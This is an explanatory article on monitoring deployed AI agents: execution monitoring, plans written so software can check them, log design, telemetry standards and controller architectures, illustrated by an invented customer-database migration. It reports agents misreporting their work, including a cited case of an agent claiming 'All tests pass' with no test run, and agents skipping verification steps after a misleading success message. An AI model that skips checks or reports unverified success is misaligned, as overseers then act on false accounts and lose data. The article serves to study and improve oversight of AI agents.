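# Inspectable Execution and Plan-Revision Monitoring for Deployed AI Agents

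## What it means to inspect an agent while it runs

An AI agent pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out and observing the result. Most agents that companies now sell are built around a large language model and act by calling tools to run commands, edit files, query databases and fill in web forms. Inspecting such an agent while it runs means finding out what it is about to do, what it has done and whether its actions had their expected effects, early enough for a person or another program to step in. Roboticists call this execution monitoring. The survey *Execution Monitoring* (Fritz, 2005) traces the work back to Shakey, a robot whose designers described its execution system in 1972. Developers of language-model agents came to the problem much later and often call it observability or runtime monitoring.

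The word "agent" has no settled definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, set four conditions. A system had to work with little human oversight, break a high-level goal into subgoals, change its environment through tools rather than only converse, and cope with under-specified instructions across related tasks. Meeting the goal condition took at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, and the environment condition required write access to a computer. Even a system that barely meets these conditions can do direct damage. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that an agent with no human in the loop may take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices. Outsiders can learn little about how developers guard against this, as Staufer and colleagues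 found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related fields in their index. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which 74% of companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, but only 21% had a mature governance model for them.

### An example: moving a customer database

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A company gives an agent the job of moving 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent states a plan of five steps:

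- S1: back up the old database
- S2: copy the records to the new database
- S3: compare the number of records in the two databases
- S4: switch the company's application over to the new database
- S5: delete the old copy

S1 succeeds. In S2 the agent calls a copying tool, which reports success without mentioning that only 9,940 records arrived and 60 are missing. If the agent carries out S3 as planned, it will find that the counts differ. But it might skip S3 because it treats the success message as sufficient confirmation, or run S3 and continue despite the mismatch. In either case, after S4 the application looks up customers in a table that lacks 60 of them, and after S5 those 60 records exist only in the backup.

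### The parts of a running agent

An agent's policy is whatever maps its present information to its next action. A policy can consist of rules that a programmer wrote, but a language-model agent has a learned policy, meaning a trained model whose rules nobody can read directly. The five steps above are the declared plan, which is the ordered list of steps that the agent or its operator has stated for the task in a form others can read.

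The controller is a layer of ordinary software between the plan and the policy. It holds the plan, decides which step is current and calls the policy or the tools to carry out that step. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), an experimental study of tool interfaces, divides the work similarly. The model interprets the request, selects a tool, fills in the arguments and makes high-level decisions about whether to continue, while the runtime software dispatches the call, enforces budgets and records what happened. In the database example, the policy chooses the copying tool, and any rule that S4 stays locked until S3 has returned two equal counts would belong to the controller. Some controllers only show the model its plan again at every turn and leave the model to work out which step comes next. Chan and colleagues use the broader term "scaffolding" for everything that structures calls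 to a model in pursuit of a goal, including prompts, memory and access to tools.

A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's reasoning text, actions and observations in one run. For the migration, it contains the copy command, the tool's success message and the text the model wrote before each step. It contains the row count of 9,940 only if something counted the rows.

A monitor is a process that checks the run in progress and can raise an alarm or intervene. A survey of robot software, *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025), defines monitoring as sensing with "an associated intention to respond", and reserves the term for checks that the planner does not call for. S3 is a step in the plan, so by that standard it is not a monitor. If the agent skips S3, the check does not happen, but a separate process that counts rows after every copy would still run.

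### Execution monitoring

*Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs* (De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski, 1998) defines execution monitoring as a robot's process of "observing the world for discrepancies between the actual world and its internal representation" and recovering from them. Later authors have taken this definition as their starting point. A discrepancy is a difference between the state of the world that the plan expects and the state that the robot observes. A process that detects discrepancies but doesn't recover from them meets only part of the definition.

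The demonstration uses a simulated robot whose program stacks lettered blocks into a tower that spells "rome" or "paris" while somebody else moves the blocks. After each action or test in the program, the monitor checks whether an outside event has changed anything. If one has, the monitor simulates the rest of the program from the new state to check whether it can still finish with its goal met. The monitor changes the program only if that simulation fails. It searches for the shortest series of extra moves that would make the rest of the program work, and inserts them before it. In the run shown in the paper, the first disturbance covers several blocks, but the monitor leaves the program alone because enough usable letters remain. The next disturbance leaves all three "o" blocks covered, so the monitor inserts a single move that takes an "r" off one of them and puts it on the table. The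 robot then continues building.

This scheme assumes that every discrepancy comes from an outside action and that the robot observes every such action. De Giacomo and colleagues call the assumption of full observation an idealization, and the database example violates both assumptions. The discrepancy came from the agent's own action, which fell short of its intended effect, and the agent observed only a success message. Fritz explains that such cases are unavoidable because of the qualification problem, which John McCarthy named in 1977. Nobody can list all the conditions under which an action has its intended effect, so any planner's model of the world will sometimes predict wrongly.

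Fichtner, Großmann and Thielscher (2003), in *Intelligent Execution Monitoring in Dynamic Environments*, note that execution monitoring has no generally accepted definition. They adopt the 1998 definition and add explanation to it, which gives three steps: detecting a discrepancy, explaining it and recovering from it. Their system was an office delivery robot.

To detect a discrepancy, the robot needs an expectation for each action. For instance, when told to go somewhere, it should change position within a certain time and keep its distance from obstacles. Explaining a discrepancy is harder because the robot observes only symptoms. A stuck robot may have lost track of its position or been blocked by a person, a bump in the floor or a closed door. Recovery depends on the cause and can mean running a prepared routine or making a new plan from the current position.

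The middle step is also needed in the database case. Counting the records makes the shortfall of 60 easy to detect, but it doesn't show the cause. The agent should run the copy again if the connection dropped near the end, but a second run will lose the same 60 records if the new database rejected them as malformed.

Fritz divides the work more finely and emphasizes a stage he calls state evaluation, which is the judgement of whether a discrepancy threatens the plan. Outside textbook problems, many discrepancies do not, and a few help. What a monitor catches depends on how that judgement is framed. Lascarides's university lecture *Planning and acting in the real world* distinguishes action monitoring, which checks whether the next action is feasible, from plan monitoring, which checks whether the rest of the plan is. Yet once the agent has passed over S3, both S4 and S5 are feasible with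 9,940 records. The agent will switch the application over and delete the old copy without an error. The goal still fails, and a monitor can catch that only if someone has written the goal down. De Giacomo and colleagues do so by adding the goal to the end of the program as a final test.

### Logs, monitors, explanations and plans

"Seeing what the agent does" can mean four different things, and a supervisor who has one can easily mistake it for another.

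A monitor acts while the agent runs, whereas a log is a record that someone reads afterwards. Chan and colleagues compare the two to a messaging service, where a moderation filter can delete a harmful message at once whether or not the company keeps chat histories. Monitoring therefore does not require a stored log, which matters to customers with confidential data. Even a complete log cannot stop a harmful action, and *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) criticizes commercial observability tools for collecting data for later inspection without influencing the agent while it acts. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a paper on early failure warnings, compares recorded traces to an aircraft's black box and a monitor to a cockpit alarm.

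A real-time monitor must decide immediately, and Chan and colleagues think it is best suited to catching violations of clear rules, such as use of a forbidden tool, a leak of sensitive data or a breached usage cap. Detecting harm that builds up slowly requires the log, as does investigating an incident. What investigators find in the log can also be used to improve the monitor.

An explanation on request is new text that the model writes after the event, when a supervisor asks why it did something or whether the job went well. The summaries that agents volunteer at the end of a task are the same kind of text. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared final reports with logs of tool calls in 5,115 sessions in which coding agents worked for real developers. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. Much of the omission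 is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Claims with no action behind them are harder to excuse. One agent reported "All tests pass" although the log contained no test run, only searches through the test files. The sessions all concern coding, and 82.9% come from one product, so the percentages may not apply to other work, but it should still be true there that the surrounding software writes the log and the agent writes the report. An agent that reports on the migration with the tool's success message in its context could easily answer that all went well.

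The operator also saw the plan before the run. Approval of its five steps establishes what the agent proposed, but not whether step S3 ever ran. Reading a plan in advance is still useful because some faults are easiest to find then. The migration plan, for example, includes an instruction to compare the counts but none for what to do if they differ.

### What there is to look at

Someone who wants to inspect a run can draw on five kinds of material:

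- The declared plan shows what the agent or its operator proposed and in what order, so that a reader can object before anything happens.
- The actions, as the software that executes them records them, show what the agent did and which steps it left out.
- The state of the world, in this case the row counts, shows whether the actions worked.
- The reasoning text that the model writes between actions can reveal an intention before the agent acts on it, or a reason for leaving the plan, if the text matches the process behind the action.
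- Internal activations, the numbers that the model computes on the way to its output, may reveal something that never appears in the text, to those who have access to the model and a method for reading them.

More material of one kind does not make up for the lack of another. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 90 studies of agent logs, warn that detailed logs may not provide enough evidence. Agent logs can include the inputs and results of every call, timestamps, costs, reasoning text and the permissions under which the agent acted. A log of the migration could include all of this and still not show that 60 records are missing, because no one queried the new database.

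### Programs and learned policies

The robot that builds the tower stores the part of its program still to run and takes its next action from there. If the monitor edits that stored program, the robot's behavior changes immediately. A supervisor who reads it knows what the robot will try next.

With a learned policy, the connection between plan and action is looser. The plan is text in the model's context, and the model computes its next action from that whole context and from its training. It may follow the plan, but it may also draw on habits from training, as Liu, Dehghan and Ganhotra (2026) observed in *From Plan to Action* when programming agents had no explicit plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, call a mismatch between the declared plan and its execution the Plan Declaration–Execution Gap. The supervisor of the migration therefore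 has to find out whether 10,000 records arrived, which is the kind of question execution monitoring was developed to answer, and also whether the five steps on the screen influence what the agent does next.

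## Writing a plan and a log that can be checked

The five-line plan for the customer database gives a monitor very little to test. The step "Copy the records to the new database" doesn't specify how many records there are, what query would confirm the copy, or what to do if some are missing. A person can fill these gaps with common sense, but a program can't. The agent may also fill them differently than its operator would, so someone has to write down the missing details before the run starts.

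### What a plan step should contain

The table below describes two of the five steps in enough detail for software to test them. S2 went wrong in the example, and S5 is the hardest to reverse.

| Field | S2: copy the records | S5: delete the old copy |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Put a complete copy of the customer records where the application can use it | Stop keeping customer data in a database that nobody uses |
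| Preconditions | The new table exists and is empty; the old database is read-only | The application has run on the new database for seven days; every customer number in the old database is also in the new one, apart from accounts closed since S4; a trial restore of the S1 backup works; the database administrator has approved the deletion |
| Expected effect | The new table has 10,000 rows, and a search for customer numbers that exist only in the old table finds none | The old table no longer exists, and the application still finds a sample of 100 customers |
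| Needed by | S3, S4 and S5 | No later step |
| Permitted tools | The copying tool, with read access to the old database and write access to the new table; read-only queries on both | One delete command, limited to the old customer table; read-only queries; no write access to the backup |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, until S4, by emptying the new table | Only by restoring the S1 backup |
| Retry limit | Two more attempts, only after a lost connection, and only after emptying the new table | None |
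| Alternative | If the new database rejects some records, write them to a file and leave them unchanged | Leave the old database in place, read-only |
| Person to ask | The manager responsible for customer data | The database administrator |
| Stop if | Any customer number is still missing after the last attempt | Any precondition is false, or nobody can check it |

Although no program can test the purpose field, it helps whoever has to judge a proposed change to the step. For instance, copying only the customers who bought something last year would be quicker, but it would not give the application a complete set of customers.

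Preconditions are what must be true immediately before a step starts, and a query or a named person should be able to confirm each one. The old database has to be read-only during S2 because a customer who signed up halfway through the copy would make the counts differ for a harmless reason. By S5, the counts will differ anyway because the application will have been adding customers to the new database for a week, so S5 compares individual customer numbers instead of totals. The qualification problem implies that no list of preconditions is complete, so it makes sense to favour conditions that are easy to test or would cause serious problems if wrongly assumed to hold.

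The expected effect should describe the state of the database, not what the tool reports. If S2's expected effect were "the copying tool reports success", the faulty run would pass. A row count is better, but a copy that lost 60 customers and duplicated 60 others would still have 10,000 rows. The search for missing customer numbers catches that case, but the original S3 does not because it only compares totals.

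Researchers in automated planning call the connection between an effect and the later step that relies on it a causal link. If the "needed by" field is filled in, a monitor can determine whether a discrepancy matters and how long to keep checking an effect. S2's effect must still hold when S4 and S5 start, so the monitor should detect if a colleague empties the new table after S3. If the copying tool fails to write a progress report that no step uses, the run can continue.

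A list of permitted tools lets the controller refuse a forbidden call before it happens. Without the restriction to read access in S2, an agent told to make the two counts equal could do so by deleting 60 records from the old database.

When to check a step depends on how easily it can be undone. S2 can be checked after it runs, because emptying the new table restores the original state. Undoing S5 requires restoring the backup, so nearly all of its checks are preconditions.

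The last four rows add the failure handling that the original plan lacked. In S2, the retry limit covers a dropped connection, and the alternative covers malformed records. Agents without a written limit do repeat themselves. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that failed to make an edit, then tried the same edit again before returning to the file to look for another place to change. The controller should count the attempts, since a model may lose count in a long context.

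### Five ways to write the plan

The same plan can take several forms, which differ in how a monitor can use them and how much work they are to write.

| Format | What a monitor can check | What it costs to write |
|---|---|---|
| Prose to-do list | Whether the steps happened, and in what order, once someone has matched commands to steps | A few minutes, plus the matching later |
| Typed list of steps | Also each precondition, effect, tool and retry limit | Someone must turn every expectation into a query, a number or a name |
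| Dependency graph | Also which later steps a failure affects and which can go ahead | Someone must work out what each step needs |
| Executable code | Whether each test in the code passed before the next command ran | Programming and testing |
| Formal planning language | Before the run, whether the steps lead to the goal; during it, whether each condition still holds | A formal model of every action, usually by a specialist |

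Coding agents mostly get their plans as prose. SWE-agent and OpenHands, two open-source programs that let a language model repair software, both put a list of instructions in the model's prompt. The steps in SWE-agent's list are to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, edit the code, run tests and think about edge cases. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu and colleagues call such a plan only "advisory", because nothing in the software enforces it.

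A typed list has fixed fields, and each field accepts only one kind of content. For example, the retry limit must be a whole number, and a permitted tool must come from a list of existing tools. Software can then reject an incomplete plan before the run. This check would have exposed the missing instructions for a mismatch in S3.

A numbered list implies that each step depends on the one before it, which is often untrue. In the migration, the deletion (S5) needs the backup from S1, but the copy (S2) doesn't, because it only reads from the old database. A dependency graph would show that if the backup fails, the copy can still go ahead but the deletion can't.

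Code goes further because it can make the agent wait. The following lines put a test in front of S4:

```python
if missing_customers(old, new) == []:
    switch_application(new)
else:
    ask("customer data manager")
```

If this program is the agent's only way to switch the application over, the agent cannot skip the test. But code mixes the plan with the details of carrying it out. The purpose of a command appears only if the programmer adds a comment, and a general-purpose monitor can't predict what an arbitrary program will do next. De Giacomo and colleagues' monitor for the tower of blocks could simulate the rest of the robot's program only because they had also written a formal model of each action.

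Formal planning languages include that model. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which many automated planners accept as input, describes each action's preconditions and effects in logic, so software can verify that a sequence of steps reaches the goal if the model is right. PLEXIL, a language that NASA developed for carrying out plans, attaches conditions for starting, ending, skipping and repeating to each part of a plan. It also has invariant conditions, which must hold throughout, such as "the old database stays read-only" in S2. NASA has used PLEXIL for the percussion drill on the Curiosity rover, where a mistake would be serious enough to justify a lot of modelling. A company that moves one database once would hardly benefit enough to justify that work. A typed list is probably the best choice for such a job, and filling in the "needed by" field already makes it a dependency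 graph. The company can use code only for the few steps, such as S4 and S5, where skipping a check does real damage.

### How large a step should be

If the plan were a single step, "migrate the customer records", the agent would decide by itself whether to count the rows and when to delete the old copy, and the supervisor would see only one step in progress until the migration ended. Even S2 leaves a decision to the agent, because many copying tools let the caller choose whether to halt at a bad record or skip it. An agent that chooses to skip can lose the records of 60 customers without departing from the plan.

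Very small steps have the opposite problem. Suppose the plan divides S2 into 100 batches of 100 records, the first batch times out, and the agent switches to batches of 50. The remaining 99 steps are now wrong, although the migration is going well. A monitor would either raise an alarm at each step or send the supervisor a revision to approve that doesn't affect the result. A supervisor who gets many such requests is likely to stop reading them.

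Coding agents receive coarse plans. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) reports that runs of SWE-agent and OpenHands average about 35 distinct actions, while the standard repair plan has four phases. Nobody could list those actions in advance, because the agent doesn't know which file contains the bug until it has searched. A reasonable compromise is to end a step wherever there is something to test, wherever the permissions change, and before any irreversible action. Decisions inside a step can then become restrictions on its tools. For example, S2 can stay a single step if its list of permitted tools requires the copying tool to run with "halt on error".

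### What the log should contain

A log entry should let a reader match an action with the plan and with the evidence that the agent had at the time. For S2, in the version of the story where the agent skips the count, an entry might look like this:

- Step: S2, first attempt
- Plan version: 1
- Action and arguments: copy table "customers" from old to new; on error: skip
- Raw tool result: "status: success"
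- Decision: omit S3 and go on to S4
- Stated reason: "All records were copied successfully, so a separate count is unnecessary"

Without the step identifier, someone who finds two copy commands in a log can't tell whether the second is a retry of S2 or a new copy the agent made for another purpose. The plan version matters because "S3" may refer to a different check after the plan changes. A separate revision record explains the change.

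The arguments of a tool call may explain a failure. If the agent called the tool with "on error: skip", the tool skipped records because of that setting, and running it again with the same arguments would lose the same records. If the log entry gave only the tool's name, an investigator would have to guess the cause.

The most important separation is between the raw result and the agent's account of it. In the entry above, the word "all" appears in the stated reason but not in the tool's result, so the agent inferred it. A log that kept only the agent's sentence would make this inference look like a fact, and a later reader couldn't trace its source. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich caught the false "All tests pass" only because they had a separate log of tool calls.

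The same separation protects the agent. On long tasks, many agents make room in their context by replacing older parts with a summary. If that summary contains "all records copied", the model will base its decisions about S4 and S5 on those words. For these reasons, the controller or the tool software should write the raw results to storage that the agent can read but not change, and the agent's own text should refer to them by an identifier. A raw result may still be misleading, as "status: success" was, but an investigator can then see that the fault began with the tool's message. The log should also include the agent's stated reason for a choice, as a record of what the model wrote, though the actual cause may differ.

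### What current products record

Many products export their logs through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats and software for recording what programs do. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a set of named fields. A span can contain other spans, so a tool call appears inside the agent run it belongs to.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* include a span for running a tool. The version online in April 2026 requires the type of operation and, if the call failed, an error type. It recommends including the tool's name and an identifier for the call. The arguments and the result are "opt-in", as are the model's instructions, inputs and outputs, so the recording software leaves them out unless somebody switches them on. OpenTelemetry explains that this content is often large and sensitive,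 storing it can be expensive, and privacy rules may restrict who can see it. For production systems with a lot of data or sensitive content, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. That arrangement would also suit raw results.

A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, covers creating and running whole agents. Its fields in April 2026 included the agent's name and version, the conversation, the model and the amount of text processed. It had no field for a plan version, a step identifier or a stated reason. If the operator had opted in to recording the model's output, a plan or a reason could appear there, but software would have to search for it.

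*Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation* (Krishnachaitanyakc, 2026), dated 2 April 2026, proposes recording an agent's planning call in its own span, called "plan". It gives the example of a research agent whose 1,200-millisecond run consists of a model call, a web search, a summarizing tool and another model call. If the answer is wrong, the operator currently can't tell whether the first model call made a bad plan or a tool returned stale data, and the two faults need different repairs. The proposal adds no new fields and leaves details such as the number of steps for later. An operator would therefore learn how long planning took and whether it ended in an error, but would still have to look in the optional model output for the plan.

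These conventions are not final. Greptime (2026), a database company, notes that they still had "Development" status in May 2026 and that version 1.37 had renamed the field for the model's provider. A monitor that looks for the old field will find nothing in newer logs. OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to a separate repository, according to its *Moved* notice. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, mentions "plan" among the agent operations in the new repository, so the proposal or something close to it may have succeeded.

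Anthropic and OpenAI both make coding agents that can export data in this way. Anthropic's *Monitoring* page for Claude Code describes metrics, events and optional traces. The metrics count things like cost, sessions and lines of code. The page lists a log event for each prompt, model request, model request error and tool result. The traces link these into spans and are still in beta. Anthropic's *Monitoring* page for Cowork, its agent for general office work, covers prompts, model requests, tool use and errors.

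Spencer Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, describes the events from both products in more detail. A tool result event records the tool's name, whether the call succeeded and how long it took. A "tool decision" event records whether the user or an automatic rule approved the call. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent guide to OpenAI's Codex command-line agent, describes a similar event with the values approved, denied and aborted. A "decision" in these logs is thus about permission to make a tool call. The agent's decision to omit S3 would not produce such an event, because there was no call to approve.

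Niemi explains that Claude Code exports no telemetry until the user turns it on, and even then removes prompts and tool arguments by default. This protects privacy but makes inspection harder. If an agent performs the entire migration through one command-line tool, the default log will list that tool's name several times, each with a success flag and a duration, so the backup, the copy and the deletion will look alike. To check a plan, an operator has to turn on argument logging, decide who may read the arguments and how long to keep them (the law may also set requirements), and have the controller attach the step identifier and plan version to each event.

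### Reducing a long trajectory to phases

A complete log is too long to read. Jyu and colleagues found an average of 35,664 lines per trajectory across 3,973 runs of SWE-agent and OpenHands. SWE-agent's trajectories averaged 144,587 lines when it used Claude Sonnet 4. The runs come from an earlier experiment by Liu, Chen and colleagues, who ran both programs with each of four models on the same 500 real bug reports and devised two shorter representations, Graphectory and Langutory, to analyse the results.

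Graphectory is a graph whose nodes are the agent's distinct actions. Software builds it from the log, first splitting compound commands into their parts because agents often chain several operations in one line. Actions with the same type and arguments become a single node, which records each time the agent performed the action, what it observed and whether it succeeded. Arrows between nodes follow the order of events, so a repeated action shows up as a loop. Other arrows connect each directory to its files and each file to its blocks of code, so the graph shows when an agent searches back and forth instead of narrowing down. The average trajectory shrinks to about 35 nodes and 50 arrows.

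The software then assigns each action a phase. For bug repair, the phases are localization (L, finding the fault), patching (P) and validation (V). Actions that fit none of them, such as submitting the finished work, count as "general". The command alone often doesn't determine the phase, so the rules also depend on whether the agent is working on a test file and whether it has already edited the application's code. Running a test counts as localization before the first such edit and as validation after it. These rules are easy to inspect but crude in places. For example, if an agent adds a temporary line to the application's code to print a value, that edit counts as a patch, and any test the agent runs afterwards counts as validation.

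Langutory is the resulting string of letters, with a subscript for the number of consecutive actions in the same phase. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with two runs of SWE-agent on the same bug in Django, a web framework. With the model Devstral-Small, the string is L₅P₅LPV. The agent spent five actions finding and reproducing the bug and five on edits, including the repeated failures, then looked at the code again, made one more edit and ran its test. With DeepSeek-V3, the string is L₆P. The agent took six actions to find the bug, made one edit and ran no test. Both runs fixed the bug, so a score based on the outcome would treat them as equal. SWE-agent's instructions amount to L, P and V in that order, with returns to an earlier phase allowed, so the missing V shows that the second run left out validation. Compliance scores build on this comparison between the string and the instructions.

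The original Graphectory has no nodes for reasoning, because every action comes from some piece of reasoning and these pieces are hard to tell apart. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) adds them to detect an agent that keeps repeating the same thought, and splits localization into navigation and reproduction. As in the original work, the software can update the graph and the string while the agent is running, so both a monitor and someone reading old logs can use them.

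All of this depends on the phase labels being right. For *From Plan to Action*, which uses the phases navigation, reproduction, patch and validation, Liu and colleagues tested the automatic labels against human judgement. They drew 20 trajectories for each of four models and took the first action of each phase, which gave 320 actions. Two of the researchers labelled these actions without seeing the automatic labels. The agreement among the three sets of labels, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.99. This statistic corrects for agreement by luck:

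κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of label pairs that agree, and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With four equally common phases, Pₑ is about 0.25, so a kappa of 0.99 means that about 99.3% of pairs agree and the labels differ on only a few of the 320 actions.

The result is strong evidence that the rules work on clear cases, but weaker evidence that they work on difficult ones. Both annotators were among the paper's authors and knew what the phases were supposed to mean. The first action of a phase is also likely to be more typical than, say, the ninth edit in a tangled run. And multiplying 20 trajectories by four models and four phases gives the right total, 320, only if every sampled trajectory contained all four phases, so the test apparently left out runs that skipped a phase,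 which are the runs a supervisor most wants to find.

Some evidence suggests that the shorter form helps people as well. Jyu and colleagues built a browser tool that displays the graph and gave five participants ten minutes to find trajectories with particular features, such as a command repeated at least 20 times. The participants got 2 of 25 answers right with SWE-agent's ordinary text viewer and 21 with the graph. The group was tiny, everyone used the text viewer first, and the researchers acknowledge that the tasks may favour a visual display. None of the tasks required participants to judge whether the agent had done its job properly.

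Other kinds of work need their own phases and rules. For the migration, the letters could be B for backup, C for copy, V for verifying the count, A for switching the application and D for deletion. A run that skips the count would produce BCAD, which is clearly missing the V. But an agent that counts the rows, gets 9,940 and carries on anyway would produce BCVAD, the sequence the plan prescribes. Jyu and colleagues link every node to its raw result, and a reader or monitor has to look there to find the number.

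## Choosing the controller that carries out the plan

In the BCVAD run, the agent counted 9,940 rows and switched the application over anyway. A reader of the log can discover this afterwards, but a controller could have refused to start S4. Whether a controller can refuse a step depends on how its developers built it. In older designs from robotics and video games, programmers write the rules that choose the next step before the run begins. Many language-model agents write their own plans, and their controllers either enforce the plan or only show it to the model.

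### Rules written before the run

A finite state machine has states, which are the situations a task can be in, and transitions, which move the task to another state when something happens. The migration could have the states "backing up", "copying", "checking", "switching", "waiting", "deleting" and "stopped". From "checking", the task moves to "switching" if no customer numbers are missing. If some are missing, it goes back to "copying" if the connection dropped and attempts remain, and otherwise to "stopped", where the controller alerts the data manager. No transition connects "copying" directly to "switching", so the agent can't skip S3 as long as only the controller can call the switching tool.

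A state machine shows an observer the current state and every state that could follow it. But the machine can respond to a failure only if someone wrote a transition for that failure. A rule that applies throughout, such as "stop if the old database becomes writable", needs a transition from every state where that could happen. Seven states allow up to 42 transitions between them, and a diagram of that size is hard to check by eye.

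A behaviour tree is easier to extend. Game programmers popularized it for computer-controlled characters, and roboticists took it up later. Its leaves are actions and tests. At short intervals the controller sends a signal called a tick down from the root, and each node that receives it returns "success", "failure" or "running". A sequence node works through its children in order and fails as soon as one of them fails. A fallback node tries its children in order and succeeds as soon as one of them succeeds. Part of the migration could look like this, with one retry instead of the two that the plan allows:

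```
Sequence
  Action: back up the old database
  Fallback
    Sequence
      Action: copy the records
      Test: no customer numbers are missing
    Sequence
      Test: the connection dropped during the copy
      Action: empty the new table
      Action: copy the records
      Test: no customer numbers are missing
    Action: alert the data manager and return "failure"
  Action: switch the application over
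```

Suppose the new database rejects 60 malformed records. The copying tool reports success, but the next test fails, so the fallback node tries its second branch, which also fails because the connection didn't drop. The controller alerts the manager, the fallback node returns "failure", and the sequence ends before the switch. A programmer can add a branch to handle rejected records differently without changing the rest of the tree. An observer can see the latest status of every node. The controller can also repeat a test at every tick during a long action, so it could stop the copy if the old database became writable, as long as the copying tool accepts a stop command.

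A belief–desire–intention (BDI) interpreter, a design from the 1980s, leaves the order of steps more open. Its beliefs are its current information about the world, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it is carrying out. A programmer supplies a library of small plans. Each plan has a goal that it serves and a condition under which it applies. The interpreter repeats a cycle:

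1. It updates its beliefs from new observations.
2. It picks a goal and finds the plans for that goal whose conditions hold.
3. It chooses one of those plans and carries out the next step.
4. If the step fails, it drops the plan and tries another applicable one.

When a plan fails, some BDI languages try alternative plans automatically, while in others the programmer has to write a plan that responds to the failure. If no applicable plan is left, the goal fails, and the larger plan that needed it must handle the failure.

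For S2, the library might contain a fast bulk copy, a copy in small batches for unreliable connections, and a copy that writes rejected records to a file. If the interpreter chooses the batch copy, an observer can trace the choice to the belief that the connection dropped. But nobody can read the full order of steps in advance, because it depends on what happens during the run. Each new plan starts from whatever the failed one left behind. If the bulk copy transferred 9,940 records before it failed, the batch copy will duplicate them unless it empties the table first.

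In any of these controllers, a language model can carry out the steps while written rules decide which step comes next. The rules cover only situations that someone foresaw. If the new database runs out of disk space and no rule covers that, the controller can at best stop and ask the supervisor, which is probably what the supervisor would want anyway before an irreversible deletion.

### Plans that a model writes and revises

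In a planner–executor–replanner loop, a language model writes the list of steps. An executor, often the same model with a different prompt, carries out the current step. A replanner then reads the result and either keeps or rewrites the remaining steps. This loop can respond to the full disk without a rule written for it in advance. An observer can see the plan, the current step and, if the controller stores them, all earlier versions of the plan.

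The controller enforces only the current plan, and a replanner that reads "status: success" can remove S3 from that plan. To guarantee that the check runs, the controller has to restrict plan revisions as well as actions.

*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes a controller of this general kind in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California. The planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs and lists the earlier outputs each step needs. Operators can turn on a planning mode that pauses the run until they have approved, edited or rejected the steps. If a step causes an error, the controller can retry it a limited number of times, request a new plan or select the relevant tools again. Steps that control the accelerator always require human approval.

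In one demonstration, a user asked the system to vary the gap in the accelerator's insertion devices (arrays of magnets around the beam) and measure the beam's size at 30 settings. The system searched more than 10,000 control channels for the right ones, looked up three days of history to find the gap's range, wrote a measurement script, ran it and plotted the results. Hellert and colleagues estimate that an expert would need a couple of hours to prepare this by hand. The demonstration is good evidence that an approved plan can run on real equipment, but it provides little evidence of reliability. The only other case study is a wind farm tutorial with mock data, and neither includes figures on how often plans failed or recovery worked.

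Approving a plan also leaves open who decides that a step is finished. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives that decision to a verifier rather than to the actor that did the work. In this agent, which uses ordinary desktop software, a planner proposes a subgoal, the actor attempts it, and the verifier looks for evidence in files, command output or the state of the application. The controller keeps a short record of what the current subgoal requires, useful values such as file paths, and the evidence collected so far. Each requirement has the status "pending", "verified" or "invalidated", which only the verifier's decision can change. If progress stalls, the controller uses the evidence to choose whether to try again, make a new plan, run an extra check, repair the environment or hand over to a person.

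In one run, the agent had to extract an image from an attached document and set it as the desktop wallpaper. The actor appeared to have exported the image, but the verifier found no matching file and left the requirement pending. The agent moved on to the wallpaper only after a command run during recovery confirmed that the image was on the disk. A controller that worked this way would leave S2 pending at 9,940 rows.

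Wu and colleagues tested StructAgent on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications. The model Qwen3.5-27B completed 31.6% of the tasks alone and 62.2% with StructAgent. A stronger model, MiniMax-M3, improved only from 75.2% to 78.9%. Another framework, Agent S3, brought Qwen3.5-27B to 60.2% under matched conditions, so verified progress may account for little of that model's gain with StructAgent.

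The verifier also makes mistakes. In a test on 354 finished runs, it recognized 81% of the true completions, compared with 67% for a verifier that saw only screenshots. But based on the published scores, more than a quarter of the completions it accepted were false. When Wu and colleagues examined 83 failed runs, they attributed 30% mainly to the verifier, 33% to the actor, 30% to the planner and the rest to the environment. A supervisor should therefore check what evidence supports a "verified" label, and trust a query for missing customer numbers more than a model's judgment of a screen.

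### A plan that only stands in the prompt

In the simplest arrangement, the model receives a plan as text and then acts. Such agents commonly use the ReAct ("reasoning and acting") pattern, in which the model writes reasoning, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. An observer can see the plan and the actions, but the controller does not enforce the order of the steps or their completion. If a step fails, the model decides what to do.

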